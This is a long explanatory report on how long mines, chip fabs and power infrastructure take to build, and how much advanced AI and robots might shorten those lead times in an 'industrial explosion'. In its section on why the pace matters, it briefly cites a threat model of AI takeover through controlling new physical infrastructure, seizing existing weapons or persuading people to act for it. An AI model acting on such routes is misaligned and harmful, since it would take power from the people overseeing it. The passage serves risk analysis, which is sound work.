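# How long mines, chip fabs and power plants take to build, and how much advanced AI could shorten it

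## What is being claimed, and what counts as a lead time?

An industrial explosion is a hypothetical period of self-reinforcing growth in physical production, in which automated factories build more automated factories. It assumes full automation, meaning that AI and robots can do every task that human workers now do. Modern economies already use machines to make machines, but people have to operate them, and factories can't produce more workers. If robots could fill those jobs, a country could turn most of its output back into robots, power stations and factories, and growth would compound. The usual measure of such growth is the doubling time, which is how long industrial capital or output takes to double, currently a few decades.

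Some researchers think full automation would cut the time it takes to double physical production to about a year. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), which describes itself as a rough research note, estimates about that long for the first doubling of robots, though one of its appendices concludes with a looser "a few years". *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates roughly a year for physical output, using US government statistics on what each industry buys from every other. Binder's estimate assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost, and he writes that current systems are not close to it. He also expects the first doubling of the whole economy to take several years, because today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools that make them.

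Sceptics point to how long industrial projects take. Mines take an average of sixteen years to get from discovery to production, according to the data firm S&P Global (2026). Large power plants and fabs, the factories that make computer chips, also take years. If a project started today will produce nothing until the 2030s or 2040s, it is hard to see how industry could double next year and again the year after.

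Few people have checked one set of claims against the other. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, argues that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI might become and much less about how hard particular things are to build. It asks for estimates that choose a specific technology, state what the AI can do, and then work out how long the building takes. It names one public example, a minimal solar power system that Binder designed for an economy with abundant robot labour.

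### Why the pace matters

Davidson and Hadshar argue that a faster industrial explosion would let an AI overthrow humanity sooner, because "many routes to AI takeover go via AI controlling new physical infrastructure". An AI that sought power through its own robot factories, energy supply and weapons would have to wait for them to be built. But an AI that seized existing weapons, or persuaded people to act for it, would need no new factories, so long build times would give no protection against it.

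Binder notes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles yearly means four times the production. If the economy doubled every five years, it would mean only about a third more. A military planner comparing rival states would therefore care a great deal whether the doubling time is one year or five. In the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world combined, and whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial one.

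New power stations and fabs would also speed up AI research by supplying more computing power, and some technologies cannot advance until someone builds the equipment for experiments. The benefits of advanced AI also depend on construction. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* draws a reassuring conclusion from this kind of dependence. It argues that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI systems, and that this would hold even if AI began to improve itself. Build times are among the easier of these limits to measure, but they are less reassuring the more AI could shorten them, and some shortening seems likely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025)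 expects a fairly gradual start because humans would have to help build the first capable robots, but adds that AI systems could design those robots and manage the people building them.

### What a lead time includes

Lead time is the time from the first step of a project to first production. Construction time is only the part between the start of building and first operation. Mixing them up causes confusion, because the same plant can have a construction time of three years and a lead time of seven. A mine's lead time starts when the deposit is discovered. Manalo (2025), in *From 6 years to 18 years*, attributes much of the recent lengthening of mine lead times to exploration, permitting and financing, which mostly come before construction. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts construction of US chip fabs between 2010 and 2020 at around two and a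 half years, but estimates four to five years for the full lead time of a new cutting-edge fab.

Lead time also depends on whether a project is greenfield, meaning built on a new site, or brownfield, meaning an expansion or restart of an existing one. Brownfield projects can skip some of the early steps. Epoch AI allows about two years for a major upgrade of an existing fab, roughly half its figure for a new one.

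The end of a lead time is less clear-cut. After construction, engineers test the plant (commissioning) and bring it up to full output (ramp-up). Epoch AI notes that its measure ends somewhere between the first chips, most of which may be defective, and production at full capacity. The lead time as defined here includes the tests before first production but not the ramp-up that follows. An estimate of when a new plant can start supplying the next one should therefore add at least part of the ramp-up.

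Projects differ, but nearly all of them pass through four phases.

| Phase | What happens | In a mine | In a chip fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers study the site, choose the process and draw the plant | Drilling the deposit, estimating the ore, feasibility studies | Choice of site, layout of the clean rooms |
| Approval | Regulators, and others with a veto, decide whether the project may go ahead | Environmental review, mining licence | Environmental review, building permits |
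| Procurement | The developer orders equipment and waits for it | Crushers, mills, haul trucks | Lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon |
| Construction | Crews build the plant, install the equipment and test it | Pit or shaft, processing plant, first ore | Building, installation of tools, first wafers |

The phases overlap, so adding up their lengths overstates the total time. A developer can order a turbine before the permit arrives, at some risk, or pour foundations while engineers are still drawing the upper floors. The critical path determines the earliest date on which a project can finish. *Ten Best Practices*, from the US Government Accountability Office, defines it as "the path of longest duration through the sequence of activities".

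Suppose a data centre takes eighteen months to build and needs a large power transformer, which takes roughly thirty months to procure according to Knowledge at Wharton's *AI's Supply Chain Problem*. If the developer orders the transformer when construction starts, the site will open no earlier than thirty months later. Halving the building time would not bring the opening forward, because the building is not on the critical path. Ordering the transformer a year sooner would bring it forward by a year.

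### Four causes of delay

To judge whether AI could speed up a stalled project, we need to know the cause of the delay, because knowing the phase is not enough. Four causes account for most of the lead time.

Thinking work is what engineers, geologists, lawyers and planners do at a desk, such as interpreting drill results, drawing pipework, writing permit applications and revising the schedule when a delivery is late. AI could plausibly take over this work first because it doesn't require robots.

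Permission means needing someone else's consent. Regulators and courts are the obvious cases, but landowners, grid operators and lenders can also hold a project up.

When a manufacturer's order book is full, new orders wait in a queue. This waiting probably accounts for much of the two and a half years it takes to get a transformer, since winding and assembling one should take far less time.

Physical process covers the time that physical changes to materials take, such as concrete hardening or a wafer passing through each of the steps that turn it into chips. A process's physical floor is the shortest time it can take, however well people plan it.

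A single phase can involve several of these causes. Approval includes waiting for the regulator and the thinking work of writing the environmental study that the regulator reads. Construction includes physical processes and a lot of manual labour that robots could do around the clock under full automation. Queue time is the time when nobody is working on a project because it is waiting for permission or equipment from a supplier, a regulator or a grid operator.

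In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives a similar list of what would still hold progress back if intelligence became abundant. It includes the speed of the outside world, physical laws and "constraints from humans" such as legal requirements, which match physical process and permission fairly well. It also includes a lack of data and the inherent unpredictability of some systems. He doesn't list equipment queues separately, perhaps because they reflect a shortage of manufacturing capacity that more factories could relieve, although those factories have lead times too.

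Amodei adds that constraints that look hard in the short run may soften later, as intelligence makes it possible to work around them. The minimum time a step physically takes depends on the method, which engineers can sometimes change. No planner can make a given slab of concrete harden in an hour, but a better design might need less concrete on the critical path.

### How much a partial speed-up helps

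Suppose AI speeds up some of a project and leaves the rest alone. Let p be the share of the project's total time that the faster work used to take, and let s be how many times faster that work becomes. The old project took one unit of time. The new one takes (1 − p) for the untouched part plus p/s for the faster part, so the project as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Suppose engineering takes up 40% of a ten-year project, a share chosen only for illustration. If AI makes engineering instantaneous, the project takes six years and is 1.67 times faster. If AI makes engineering ten times faster, the project takes 6.4 years and is 1.56 times faster. The tenfold speedup already achieves 90% of the possible time saving from engineering, so any further large saving has to come from the other six years.

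The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another and that the part that isn't sped up takes as long as before, but either assumption can be wrong. If engineers were drawing plans while the regulator was reviewing the site, faster drawing saves less time than the formula gives, and perhaps none. The savings can also be larger than the formula gives, because good planning can rearrange the other 60%. For example, Epoch AI points out that a developer can start on permits before the funding is in place. Under full automation, p also grows, because robots would speed up manual work as well as desk work. That would leave mostly permits, queues and physical processes in (1 − p).

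### Why a lead time is not a doubling time

Even if a plant takes three years to build, industry could double in less than three years, because many projects can run at once and growth depends on how many finish each year.

If an industry with 100 plants doubles every year, it will have 800 plants in three years. If each plant takes three years to build, the 700 new ones must all be under way today, seven for every plant in operation. This is possible, but the 100 working plants, or somebody else, must supply steel, machinery and labour to 700 building sites that produce nothing yet. With a sixteen-year lead time, yearly doubling would need 65,535 projects in progress for every one in operation. Much of a mine's sixteen years ties up little equipment, so the resources needed would not rise in proportion, but no industry has that many projects under way for its size. Long lead times slow growth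 by tying up resources, and the effect is more severe the faster the growth.

Output can also double in less time than it takes to build a factory, at least from a small base. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that production of humanoid robots doubled every six months between 2022 and 2025, while a new factory in China usually takes ten to twelve months to build. They warn against reading much into this, since the world made only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and most buyers wanted them for research or marketing. They add that lead times do set how long growth takes to respond to new demand. If demand for robots jumped tomorrow, output could not rise much above its existing trend until the first new factories opened.

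One disagreement is whether money can make up for long lead times. A commenter on Binder's technical post, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, suspected that advanced chip production would be the bottleneck. The reply was that a sector with long lead times can compensate by expanding its production. The commenter still doubted that even massively increased spending could do this for a very complex industry that had to grow enormously.

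The reply also assumes that investors will fund each new wave of plants before seeing returns from the last. Epoch AI expects investors in AI computing to be more cautious, building in steps of perhaps tenfold and checking the returns before committing to the next. Projects would then run one after another, and lead time would govern the pace. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year of lead time, which would move a trillion-dollar computing cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. It concedes that massive upfront spending, backed by enough political will, could shorten this. Binder thinks that rivalry between companies and between countries would push the machines' owners to reinvest most of what the machines produce.

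## Why does a new mine take about sixteen years?

The sixteen-year average comes from a study that S&P Global updates every year. *From Discovery to Delay* (Manalo, 2026) covers 232 deposits. Companies discovered and opened 203 of them between 1990 and 2025, taking 14 years on average. Nobody has built the other 29, though each has had a feasibility study, the detailed engineering and cost plan that lenders want before they pay for construction. For these, Manalo used the owners' expected opening dates, or estimated a date where the owners gave none, and got an average of nearly 30 years. The unbuilt deposits, one in eight of the sample, raise the overall average from 14 years to 16.

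### Which deposits count

Manalo describes 30 years as five times the lead time of the 1990s, which would put the 1990s figure at about six years. His sample can't support that comparison because it contains only deposits found since 1990, which leaves out the slower mines that opened in the 1990s. A mine that opened in 1999, for example, appears only if it took nine years or less.

Lead times have probably still grown, though by much less. In an earlier edition, Manalo (2024) found an average of 12.7 years for mines that opened between 2005 and 2009 and 17.9 years for those that opened between 2020 and 2023. That sample included deposits found as early as the 1980s, so the cut-off distorts it less. MinEx Consulting, in *Time delay between discovery and development* (2017), avoided this problem by grouping deposits by decade of discovery and measuring what share of each group had become mines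 after a given number of years. A smaller share of recent discoveries had become mines, and the delay was longer.

This kind of average also leaves out deposits that never become mines, which make up more than half of all discoveries, according to MinEx Consulting's *The fingerprint of a successful discovery* (2025). For example, Ecuador's government granted the Loma Larga gold project an environmental licence in June 2025 but revoked it four months later, after Indigenous groups, farmers and local authorities protested that the site lay near an important water source. Manalo then took the project off his list, so its failure doesn't lengthen the average. On the other hand, Manalo (2023) excluded some satellite mines, which need less construction because they use a nearby mine's plant.

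The choice of deposits is also the main reason S&P's figures for the United States differ so much. Manalo's 2023 article gave 13 years, based on only three mines. *Mine development times* (Bonakdarpour, Hoffman and Rajan, 2024) put the US average at almost 29 years, the longest of any country except Zambia. It added ten unbuilt US projects to the same three mines and assumed that any project without a start date would open in 2030. These figures imply an average of about 34 years for the ten unbuilt projects. In April 2025 Manalo gave 19.1 years. He doesn't list the US mines behind that figure, but he included only 20 unbuilt projects worldwide, compared with 141 in the 2024 report. Fewer unbuilt projects would lower the average.

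The National Mining Association, the US industry's trade body, supported the 2024 report and agreed on its scope, but Bonakdarpour and colleagues write that it gave them no data or substantive input. They also applied the 2030 assumption to every country, and it is optimistic for projects that may never open. Still, newspaper readers who see "29 years" will probably assume that S&P timed finished mines, when most of the sample is stalled projects.

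### Where the years go

Once a drill hits ore, geologists drill many more holes to produce a resource estimate, which gives the deposit's tonnage and grade. Metallurgists process samples to find out how much of the metal a plant could recover. Engineers then design the mine and price it in a series of studies, ending with the feasibility study. After that the owner needs money and the remaining permits before crews can dig the pit or shaft and build the processing plant.

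Bonakdarpour and colleagues give average times for these phases across 127 mines that opened between 2002 and 2023. The permit range in the table below comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA), as quoted by The Assay, a mining magazine.

| Step | Time | Work or waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration drilling, resource estimate, metallurgical tests, feasibility study | 11.9 years together | Work, with pauses of unknown length |
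| Permits | 1 to 10 years, partly overlapping the studies | Work on surveys and applications, then waiting |
| Financing and the decision to build | 1.5 years | Mostly waiting |
| Pit or shaft, processing plant | 2.3 years | Work |
| Ramp-up | Mostly after the count ends | Work |

The whole sequence averages 15.7 years, and construction accounts for only 2.3 of them. Even if robots could build a mine overnight, the average would still be 13.4 years unless the earlier steps also got shorter.

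The average varies only a little by metal, from 15.2 years for gold mines to 16.2 for copper and 17.5 for nickel. Nickel mines take longer because the stages after the studies are slower. Their owners take 2.6 years to decide to build and 3.9 years to build, compared with 1.2 and 2.1 years for gold. Copper needs the most exploration because companies have recently been developing deep, low-grade deposits. Manalo found that open-pit mines take almost five months longer than underground ones because they spend more time in studies and permitting, though they are slightly quicker to build.

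Lead times vary far more between individual mines than between metals, and the 127 studied range from six to 32 years. Location explains part of the variation. In Canada, the period from discovery to the end of the feasibility study is about two years longer than the world average, and Manalo cites stricter regulation and the type of deposit as reasons. He estimates that permitting takes seven to ten years in the US and about two in Canada and Australia.

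### How much of it is waiting

S&P records the dates of milestones, so its averages can't separate years of drilling from years when a deposit lay untouched. The histories of the slowest mines suggest that many sat idle for a long time. The Celestial nickel mine in the Philippines took 29 years, twelve of them after its feasibility studies ended. Its ownership changed several times, and the owners struggled to raise money. Bystrinskoye, a Russian copper mine, took 32 years. The last seven came after its feasibility study, while a partnership of a Russian company, Chinese investors and the state had trouble raising funds. At Tampakan, a copper and gold deposit in the Philippines, a provincial ban on open-pit mining lasted twelve years.

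MinEx Consulting's *Key issues affecting the time delay between discovery and development* (2014) covers about 3,500 deposits found since 1950. Neither the size of a deposit nor the depth of rock and soil covering it had a significant effect on the delay. If drilling and digging took up most of the time, large and deeply buried deposits should have taken longer to develop. Projects in low-risk countries were 30–40% quicker.

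Metal prices also affect how long a mine takes. Shaukat Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2016), in *From commodity discovery to production*, studied gold and copper discoveries from 1950 to 2014 and found that a rise in copper prices at the time of discovery could bring a mine forward by two to three years in low-income countries. Buarque, Frenzel and colleagues (2024), in *From exploration to production*, followed 397 lithium projects through development. The lithium price was an essential predictor of whether a project advanced, while the time it had already spent in development was not always relevant. Owners go ahead when they expect a profit, so a boom in demand for metal would give them more reason to do so.

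Manalo blames permits for most of the delay at unbuilt mines, but MinEx's 2025 figures suggest that permits and opposition account for about half of the problem. Of 250 copper and gold projects that had reached at least a prefeasibility study (a rougher version of the feasibility study), 52% had stalled, half of them with poor economics and half with environmental, social or governance problems.

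### Resolution, a forty-year case

The Resolution copper deposit in Arizona has faced many kinds of delay. Magma Copper found it in 1995 by drilling from the tunnels of an old mine. The ore lies 4,500 to 7,000 feet underground, according to the U.S. Forest Service's *Final Environmental Impact Statement* (2021). The mining company BHP bought Magma in 1996, and its competitor Rio Tinto joined the project in 2001 and began a larger drilling programme. Rio Tinto now owns 55% of the project and BHP owns 45%.

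The companies spent much of the early period collecting the data that engineers needed to design the mine. Crews began a shaft for this purpose in 2008 and reached its full depth of 6,943 feet in November 2014 (Copper Area, 2014). That shaft alone took longer than most mines take to build. By the time the companies started federal permitting in 2013, they had spent more than $750 million on engineering data (Scheyder, 2021, *Timeline*).

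The mine needs more than 25 permits and plans from various authorities. It also needed land at Oak Flat, which Apache people hold sacred. The mining method would collapse the ground there into a crater about 1.8 miles across. Many opponents therefore objected to the mine itself, and a faster review would not have satisfied them. In 2014 Congress approved a swap of Oak Flat for land the company owned elsewhere, on condition that the government first publish an environmental study.

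| Period | What happened | Work or waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2001 | Discovery, change of owner, further exploration | Some work |
| 2001–2013 | Drilling, shaft sinking, engineering; company seeks the land | Mostly work |
| Nov 2013 – Dec 2014 | Forest Service checks that the mine plan is complete | Waiting for the regulator |
| Dec 2014 – Mar 2016 | Forest Service has yet to open the environmental study formally | Mostly waiting |
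| Mar 2016 – Jan 2021 | Environmental study and public comment | Work by the regulator |
| Mar 2021 – Jun 2025 | Government withdraws the study, then republishes it | Waiting |
| Jun 2025 – Mar 2026 | Lawsuits, then the land swap | Waiting |
| Since Mar 2026 | Drilling, feasibility studies, state permits | Work and waiting |

The company kept working during some of the wait, for example by spending $200 million to deepen an older shaft. But it could not do some of the most important work, exploring part of the deposit, until it owned the land. Liguid reports in *Rio Tinto Secures Resolution Copper Land, Launches US$500 Million Drill Program* that Rio Tinto has to drill there before it can set dates for construction and production. The drilling depended on the land swap, which depended on an environmental study that the government had withdrawn. These steps were on the critical path, and better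 engineers could not have shortened them.

In November 2026, Rio Tinto and BHP approved another $144 million for the Resolution Copper mine (Jamasmie, 2026, *Rio Tinto injects $144M into Resolution Copper after Arizona land battle win*). The money will pay for feasibility studies and engineering. Rio Tinto hopes to open the mine in the mid-2030s, about forty years after the deposit was discovered. Under the Forest Service's plan, production would start in the sixth year of construction and building work would continue until the ninth.

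The political reversal of 2021, the best-known delay, explains only a small part of the forty years. Five years passed between the withdrawal of the study and the land swap. Without them the mine might have opened around 2030, still 35 years after discovery. The company submitted its mine plan eighteen years after discovery. For much of that time it was trying to get the land, but it was also still working out how to mine ore more than a mile underground.

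### Eagle, a faster mine

The Eagle nickel and copper mine in Michigan opened in 2014, twelve years after its discovery. The state granted its permit in 2007 under a new mining law, about a year after the feasibility study, so exploration and studies took only about four years, compared with an average of nearly twelve. Bonakdarpour and colleagues attribute the mine's speed to the quick permit, but these dates suggest that the short exploration and study period mattered more.

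The mine opened seven years later, about three times the average construction time. If the owners had started building as soon as they had the permit and kept to the average pace, Eagle would have taken seven or eight years in all, close to the six-year minimum in S&P's sample. Resolution could not simply have copied this schedule. Eagle is not on federal land, and the three US mines that opened held metal worth about $12 billion on average, compared with more than $100 billion for the ten unbuilt projects.

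### Expansions and restarts

S&P doesn't measure how long brownfield projects take, which can often reuse an existing mine's infrastructure, but its phase averages allow a rough estimate. If the ore has already been drilled and studied, the remaining steps take about 3.8 years. If the owner also has financing and permits, only the 2.3 years of construction remain. An expansion that requires a much deeper pit or a new plant would take longer.

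A discovery near an old mine does not always reach production sooner. MinEx Consulting found that these brownfield discoveries did so for copper, but found no significant difference for gold. Resolution is a brownfield discovery, and crews have reused one of the old mine's shafts.

Restarting a damaged mine can also take years. A deadly mudflow hit Grasberg, a giant copper mine in Indonesia, in September 2025. *Acid test* (2026), a Mining.com article on the IEA's latest minerals outlook, gives 2028 as the earliest date for a full recovery, even though Grasberg already had its ore body, processing plant and workforce. A mine that closed only because prices fell would presumably restart faster, if its owner had maintained it.

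The IEA expects much of the new copper by 2035 to come from existing mines, such as Lumwana in Zambia, where Barrick plans to start production from a new pit in 2028. But the cost of adding a tonne of capacity at existing copper mines has risen 65% since 2020, to levels more typical of new mines, and average ore grades have fallen 40% since 1991.

### Deposits waiting to be built

Companies could also build mines on deposits that others found long ago. MinEx Consulting's *Are we finding enough copper and gold to meet our future needs?* (2025) estimates that since 2010 the industry has added at least twice as much copper to its known resources at existing mines and old discoveries as it has found in new deposits. But companies develop fewer than 15% of copper deposits within 20 years of finding them. MinEx concludes that over the next decade the industry's inability to build new mines will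 limit supply more than a lack of discoveries will. If so, using AI to find ore faster would do little to increase supply in that period.

The 250 copper and gold projects in MinEx's other count are the closest thing to a stock of ready deposits. About 130 have stalled and about 120 are moving forward, though any with only a prefeasibility study still need more drilling and design. Around 65 of the stalled projects have poor economics. Higher metal prices would help these, and cheap robot labour might too, by lowering the cost of building and running a mine. Another 65 or so have environmental, social or governance problems, and higher prices may not win over the people who object.

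Australia has a longer list of projects and even fewer close to construction. Langford, in a trade-press summary, reports that the country has 907 critical-minerals projects, of which 13 are likely to reach a final investment decision (the owner's commitment to build) within two to four years. Only six mining projects reached that point between 2022 and June 2026, and four of them were for lithium.

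## How long does it take to build a chip fab?

A chip fab takes roughly two to five years in all, depending on the country and on which steps are counted. Most of that time goes to construction, whereas most of the time needed to open a mine comes before construction. Fabs have no equivalent of the twelve years of exploration and studies that precede the average mine, because a chipmaker doesn't have to find a deposit first.

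A fab turns blank silicon wafers into chips by building microscopic structures on them in layers, over hundreds of steps. Specialised machines, called tools, carry out these steps and cost far more than the building. In 2025 Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, an engineering firm that has worked on close to 300 fabs, put the cost of a large fab at over $20 billion, including $4–6 billion for the facility, according to Semiconductor Digest.

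### From bare ground to working chips

The company first needs a large plot with reliable power and water and little ground vibration, because vibration disturbs the tools. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate that a modern fab needs five million gallons of water a day. Governments can do some of this work in advance, as Singapore does by offering chipmakers plots that already have power and roads.

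Crews then pour the foundations and put up the shell, the building that will hold everything else. According to Blaschitz, a large fab takes 785,000 cubic yards of concrete, 83,000 tons of reinforcing steel and 30–40 million hours of work, equivalent to 7,500 to 10,000 people working full time for two years.

Inside the shell, crews fit out the cleanroom, where filtered air keeps dust off the wafers and the temperature can stay within a thousandth of a degree. They also install the systems that supply pure water, gases and chemicals and remove the waste. Engineers test all this under load before they connect the tools, as Exyte's *How a semiconductor fab becomes real* explains. A large fab has about 2,000 tools, each with around 50 connections for things like power, gas, water and exhaust, or about 100,000 in total.

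Engineers then begin process qualification, running test wafers until the whole sequence of tools reliably produces working chips. During the yield ramp that follows, they raise the share of chips that work (the yield), and the company adds tools until the fab reaches full capacity. Each test wafer takes weeks or months to pass through the line, which limits how quickly engineers can learn.

A plan by TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, for a possible fab in Texas illustrates how these phases overlap. TSMC would spend $8.6 billion on buildings between 2027 and 2029 and $14 billion on machinery and equipment between 2029 and 2032, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks*. Commercial operation would start in 2031 and full operation in 2032. TSMC hasn't committed to the project.

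### What the CSET study measured

VerWey found that about 635 greenfield fabs built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days, a little under two years, to go from the start of construction to the start of production. The data came from an industry database.

| Region | Average days, 1990–2020 |
|---|---|
| Japan | 584 |
| South Korea | 620 |
| Taiwan | 654 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 |
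| China | 701 |
| Americas | 736 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 |

The count leaves out permits and design before construction. It must include installing at least the first tools, because a fab can't produce anything without them, but it stops before the ramp-up to full output.

In the United States, the average time to build a fab rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, about two and a half years. Over the same period, the number of new fabs per decade fell from 55 to 22 in the US and rose from 14 to 95 in China. China's average build time fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s.

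VerWey blames US permitting for part of the slowdown. His data can't establish this, because they count days from the start of construction and most of the major permits come before that. Lack of practice is another possible explanation, since American companies were building fewer fabs. Taiwan doesn't fully fit that explanation, though, because its average rose from 610 days to 703 and then fell to 642, even though it built about as many fabs in each decade.

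Very large fabs, which can start at least 100,000 wafers a month, didn't take noticeably longer to build than others, with regional averages of 655 to 731 days. More crews can presumably work side by side on a larger site, although a large fab may also start production before all its tools are in place.

### Where the months go

Exyte's figures cover the earlier steps too. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* gives them by region.

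| Region | Months before construction | Months of construction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 | 24 | 38 |
| Europe | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| Singapore and Malaysia | 7 | 16 | 23 |
| Taiwan | 6 | 13 | 19 |

It isn't clear whether these totals include installing the tools. According to Semiconductor Digest, the US figure runs from permitting and design until wafer production can start, which would include them. But *End-to-End Manufacturing Excellence*, a blog post by the chipmaking materials supplier Entegris, reports a similar comparison by Blaschitz under a heading about getting a site "ready for equipment", which suggests the totals may stop before the tools are installed.

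VerWey's data suggest that Exyte stops counting earlier than he does. In the 2010s, US fabs took about 30 months from the start of construction to production, six months longer than Exyte's construction time, and Taiwanese fabs took about 21, eight months longer. Exyte may also have based its figures on faster projects than the average. Either way, Exyte's figures don't include the yield ramp.

The partial speed-up formula gives an upper limit on the speed-up from faster permits and design. In the US, 14 of the 38 months come before construction, so p is 0.37. If that phase took no time, the project would take 24 months and be 1.6 times as fast. In Taiwan, 6 of the 19 months come before construction, so p is 0.32, and the project would take 13 months and be 1.5 times as fast. Adding the extra time to reach production, six months in the US and eight in Taiwan, lowers the speed-ups to about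 1.5 and 1.3.

To save this much time, AI would have to draw up plans instantly and regulators would have to approve them instantly. Exyte gives 14 to 20 months for US permits and design but has construction starting in month 14, so some of this work probably continues during construction, and speeding it up may not finish the fab sooner.

Better planning could shorten construction as well. Blaschitz recommends "virtual commissioning", in which engineers test a digital model of the fab during design to find problems before construction. But most of the 24 months of construction would remain if AI could only do desk work.

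### Why Taiwan builds in half the time

Exyte's figures show that Taiwan builds a fab 19 months faster than the US, starting construction eight months sooner and finishing it in eleven fewer months. More than half of the gap therefore arises after construction starts, although Exyte's Blaschitz blamed permits and regulation, not the physical build, in a panel discussion described by Entegris.

Permits can also delay construction. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said that in Arizona "every step requires a permit" and that, even after approval, the work takes at least twice as long as in Taiwan (Reuters, *TSMC's US plant unlikely to get latest chip tech before Taiwan*, 2025). Much of Asia has standard construction codes for fabs, whereas American and European regulators treat each fab as a new kind of project. *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*, by the Washington think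 tank CSIS, cites a 2017 finding that permits for large US fabs can take 12 to 18 months. State and local governments issue most of these permits.

Taiwan also builds faster because its crews work around the clock, which American crews generally don't do. It builds less than twice as fast as the US, though it might build three times as fast if American crews worked a single shift and hours were the only difference. The gap is probably smaller because some of the work can't be sped up by adding hours, or because American sites already run more than one shift.

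Taiwanese builders are also more experienced. Blaschitz says their drawings have half the detail of Western ones because the crews do the same work every day. A large project can need 500 to 800 welders at its peak, more than many regions have. TSMC keeps its builders in practice. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) reports that the company had nearly 20 fab projects under way worldwide in October 2026, with new fabs in Tainan, Taiwan, due to start production in the first halves of 2027 and 2028.

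Robots that worked all night and shared what they learned between sites could remove much of the American disadvantage in construction time. They would help less in Taiwan, where crews already do most of this.

The fastest projects start installing chipmaking tools about a year after construction begins. The American chipmaker GlobalFoundries expanded its Singapore fab during the COVID-19 pandemic and moved in the first tool 12 months after crews drove the first pile, according to Exyte, which built the expansion.

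### Recent fabs in the US and Japan

Several recent projects have missed their original dates.

| Fab | Original target for production | Actual or current date |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | Late 2024 | Late 2024 |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Samsung Taylor, Texas, first fab | Second half of 2024 | 2027 |
| Intel Ohio, first fab | 2025 | No date |
| TSMC Kumamoto, Japan, first fab | End of 2024 | December 2024 |
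| TSMC Kumamoto, second fab | End of 2027 | 2028 |
| Rapidus, Hokkaido, Japan | 2027 | October 2027 to March 2028, later for AI chips |

In July 2023 TSMC delayed its first Arizona fab to 2025 because it couldn't find enough skilled construction workers (Fortune, 2023). It prepared to bring in specialists from Taiwan. High-volume production began in the fourth quarter of 2024, according to TrendForce, so TSMC made up most of the delay. NetNewsLedger gives about four years from the start of construction to first revenue. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US* gives around five years from groundbreaking to production, which can't be right because TSMC only announced the plant in 2020.

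TSMC's third Arizona fab seems likely to take more than three years from the start of construction to volume production, although TSMC reportedly plans to build its later Arizona fabs in about two years, as in Taiwan. Construction began in April 2025, and the first tools are due in September 2027, 29 months later (Chen 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). At the second fab, TSMC expects nine months to a year between the first tools and volume production. If the third follows the same pattern, production will start in mid to late 2028.

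The second fab is late partly because of business decisions. According to TechPowerUp, TSMC's then chairman said in early 2024 that the company was still discussing which technology to put in the building, and that the choice also depended on US subsidies.

Samsung began building its first fab in Taylor in 2022 and is about two years behind schedule, according to ANI's *Samsungs US chip plant nears trial run in December*. Construction stalled through 2024 and into 2025. Reports at the time attributed the stall to a lack of customers and poor yields of the chips planned for the fab, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined*. Samsung signed a contract with Tesla in July 2025 and started moving in tools nine months later.

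Samsung's second fab in Taylor, Texas, reportedly has orders for all its output, so a lack of customers doesn't seem to be the problem. TradingPedia's *Samsung 2nd Texas Fab Tapped for AMD, Nvidia HBM Supply* (2026), citing a Korean newspaper, gives November 2026 for the start of construction, February 2029 for the first tools and 2030 for mass production. That is 27 months from the start of construction to the first tools, even though, according to Taylor's mayor in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Large portion of groundwork for Samsung's second Taylor fab 'already done'*, Samsung laid the foundations along with those of the first fab.

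Intel's Ohio fab slipped from 2025 to late 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. chip fab construction is among the slowest in the world*, and no longer has an opening date. Its crews only recently installed the first major truss. In Arizona, Intel has started installing tools in a shell it finished some time ago, and it expects to open that fab by the end of 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona*. Companies can build shells before they have customers because a shell accounts for only 20–40% of a fab's cost in VerWey's figures. With a stock of empty shells, chipmakers could respond to a surge in demand much faster than Exyte's 38 months, if they could get the tools.

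TSMC's first Japanese fab, in Kumamoto, is often cited as a fast build. Work started in April 2022 and, according to DIGITIMES, construction finished at the end of 2023. Between 6,000 and 7,000 people worked there every day, and one analyst said they worked round-the-clock shifts seven days a week, according to Daily Tribune. The Asia Business Daily's *TSMC's 'Three' Speed Battle Secrets* reports that Sony, a partner in the project, had run a fab in the region since 2001 and found the site.

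Mass production began in December 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *TSMC begins mass-producing chips at newly opened fab in Japan* (2024). The whole build took 32 months, including about a year after the building was finished. This total is slightly longer than VerWey's US average for the 2010s. Fabs may have become harder to build since then, or his database may use an earlier milestone than mass production as the start of production.

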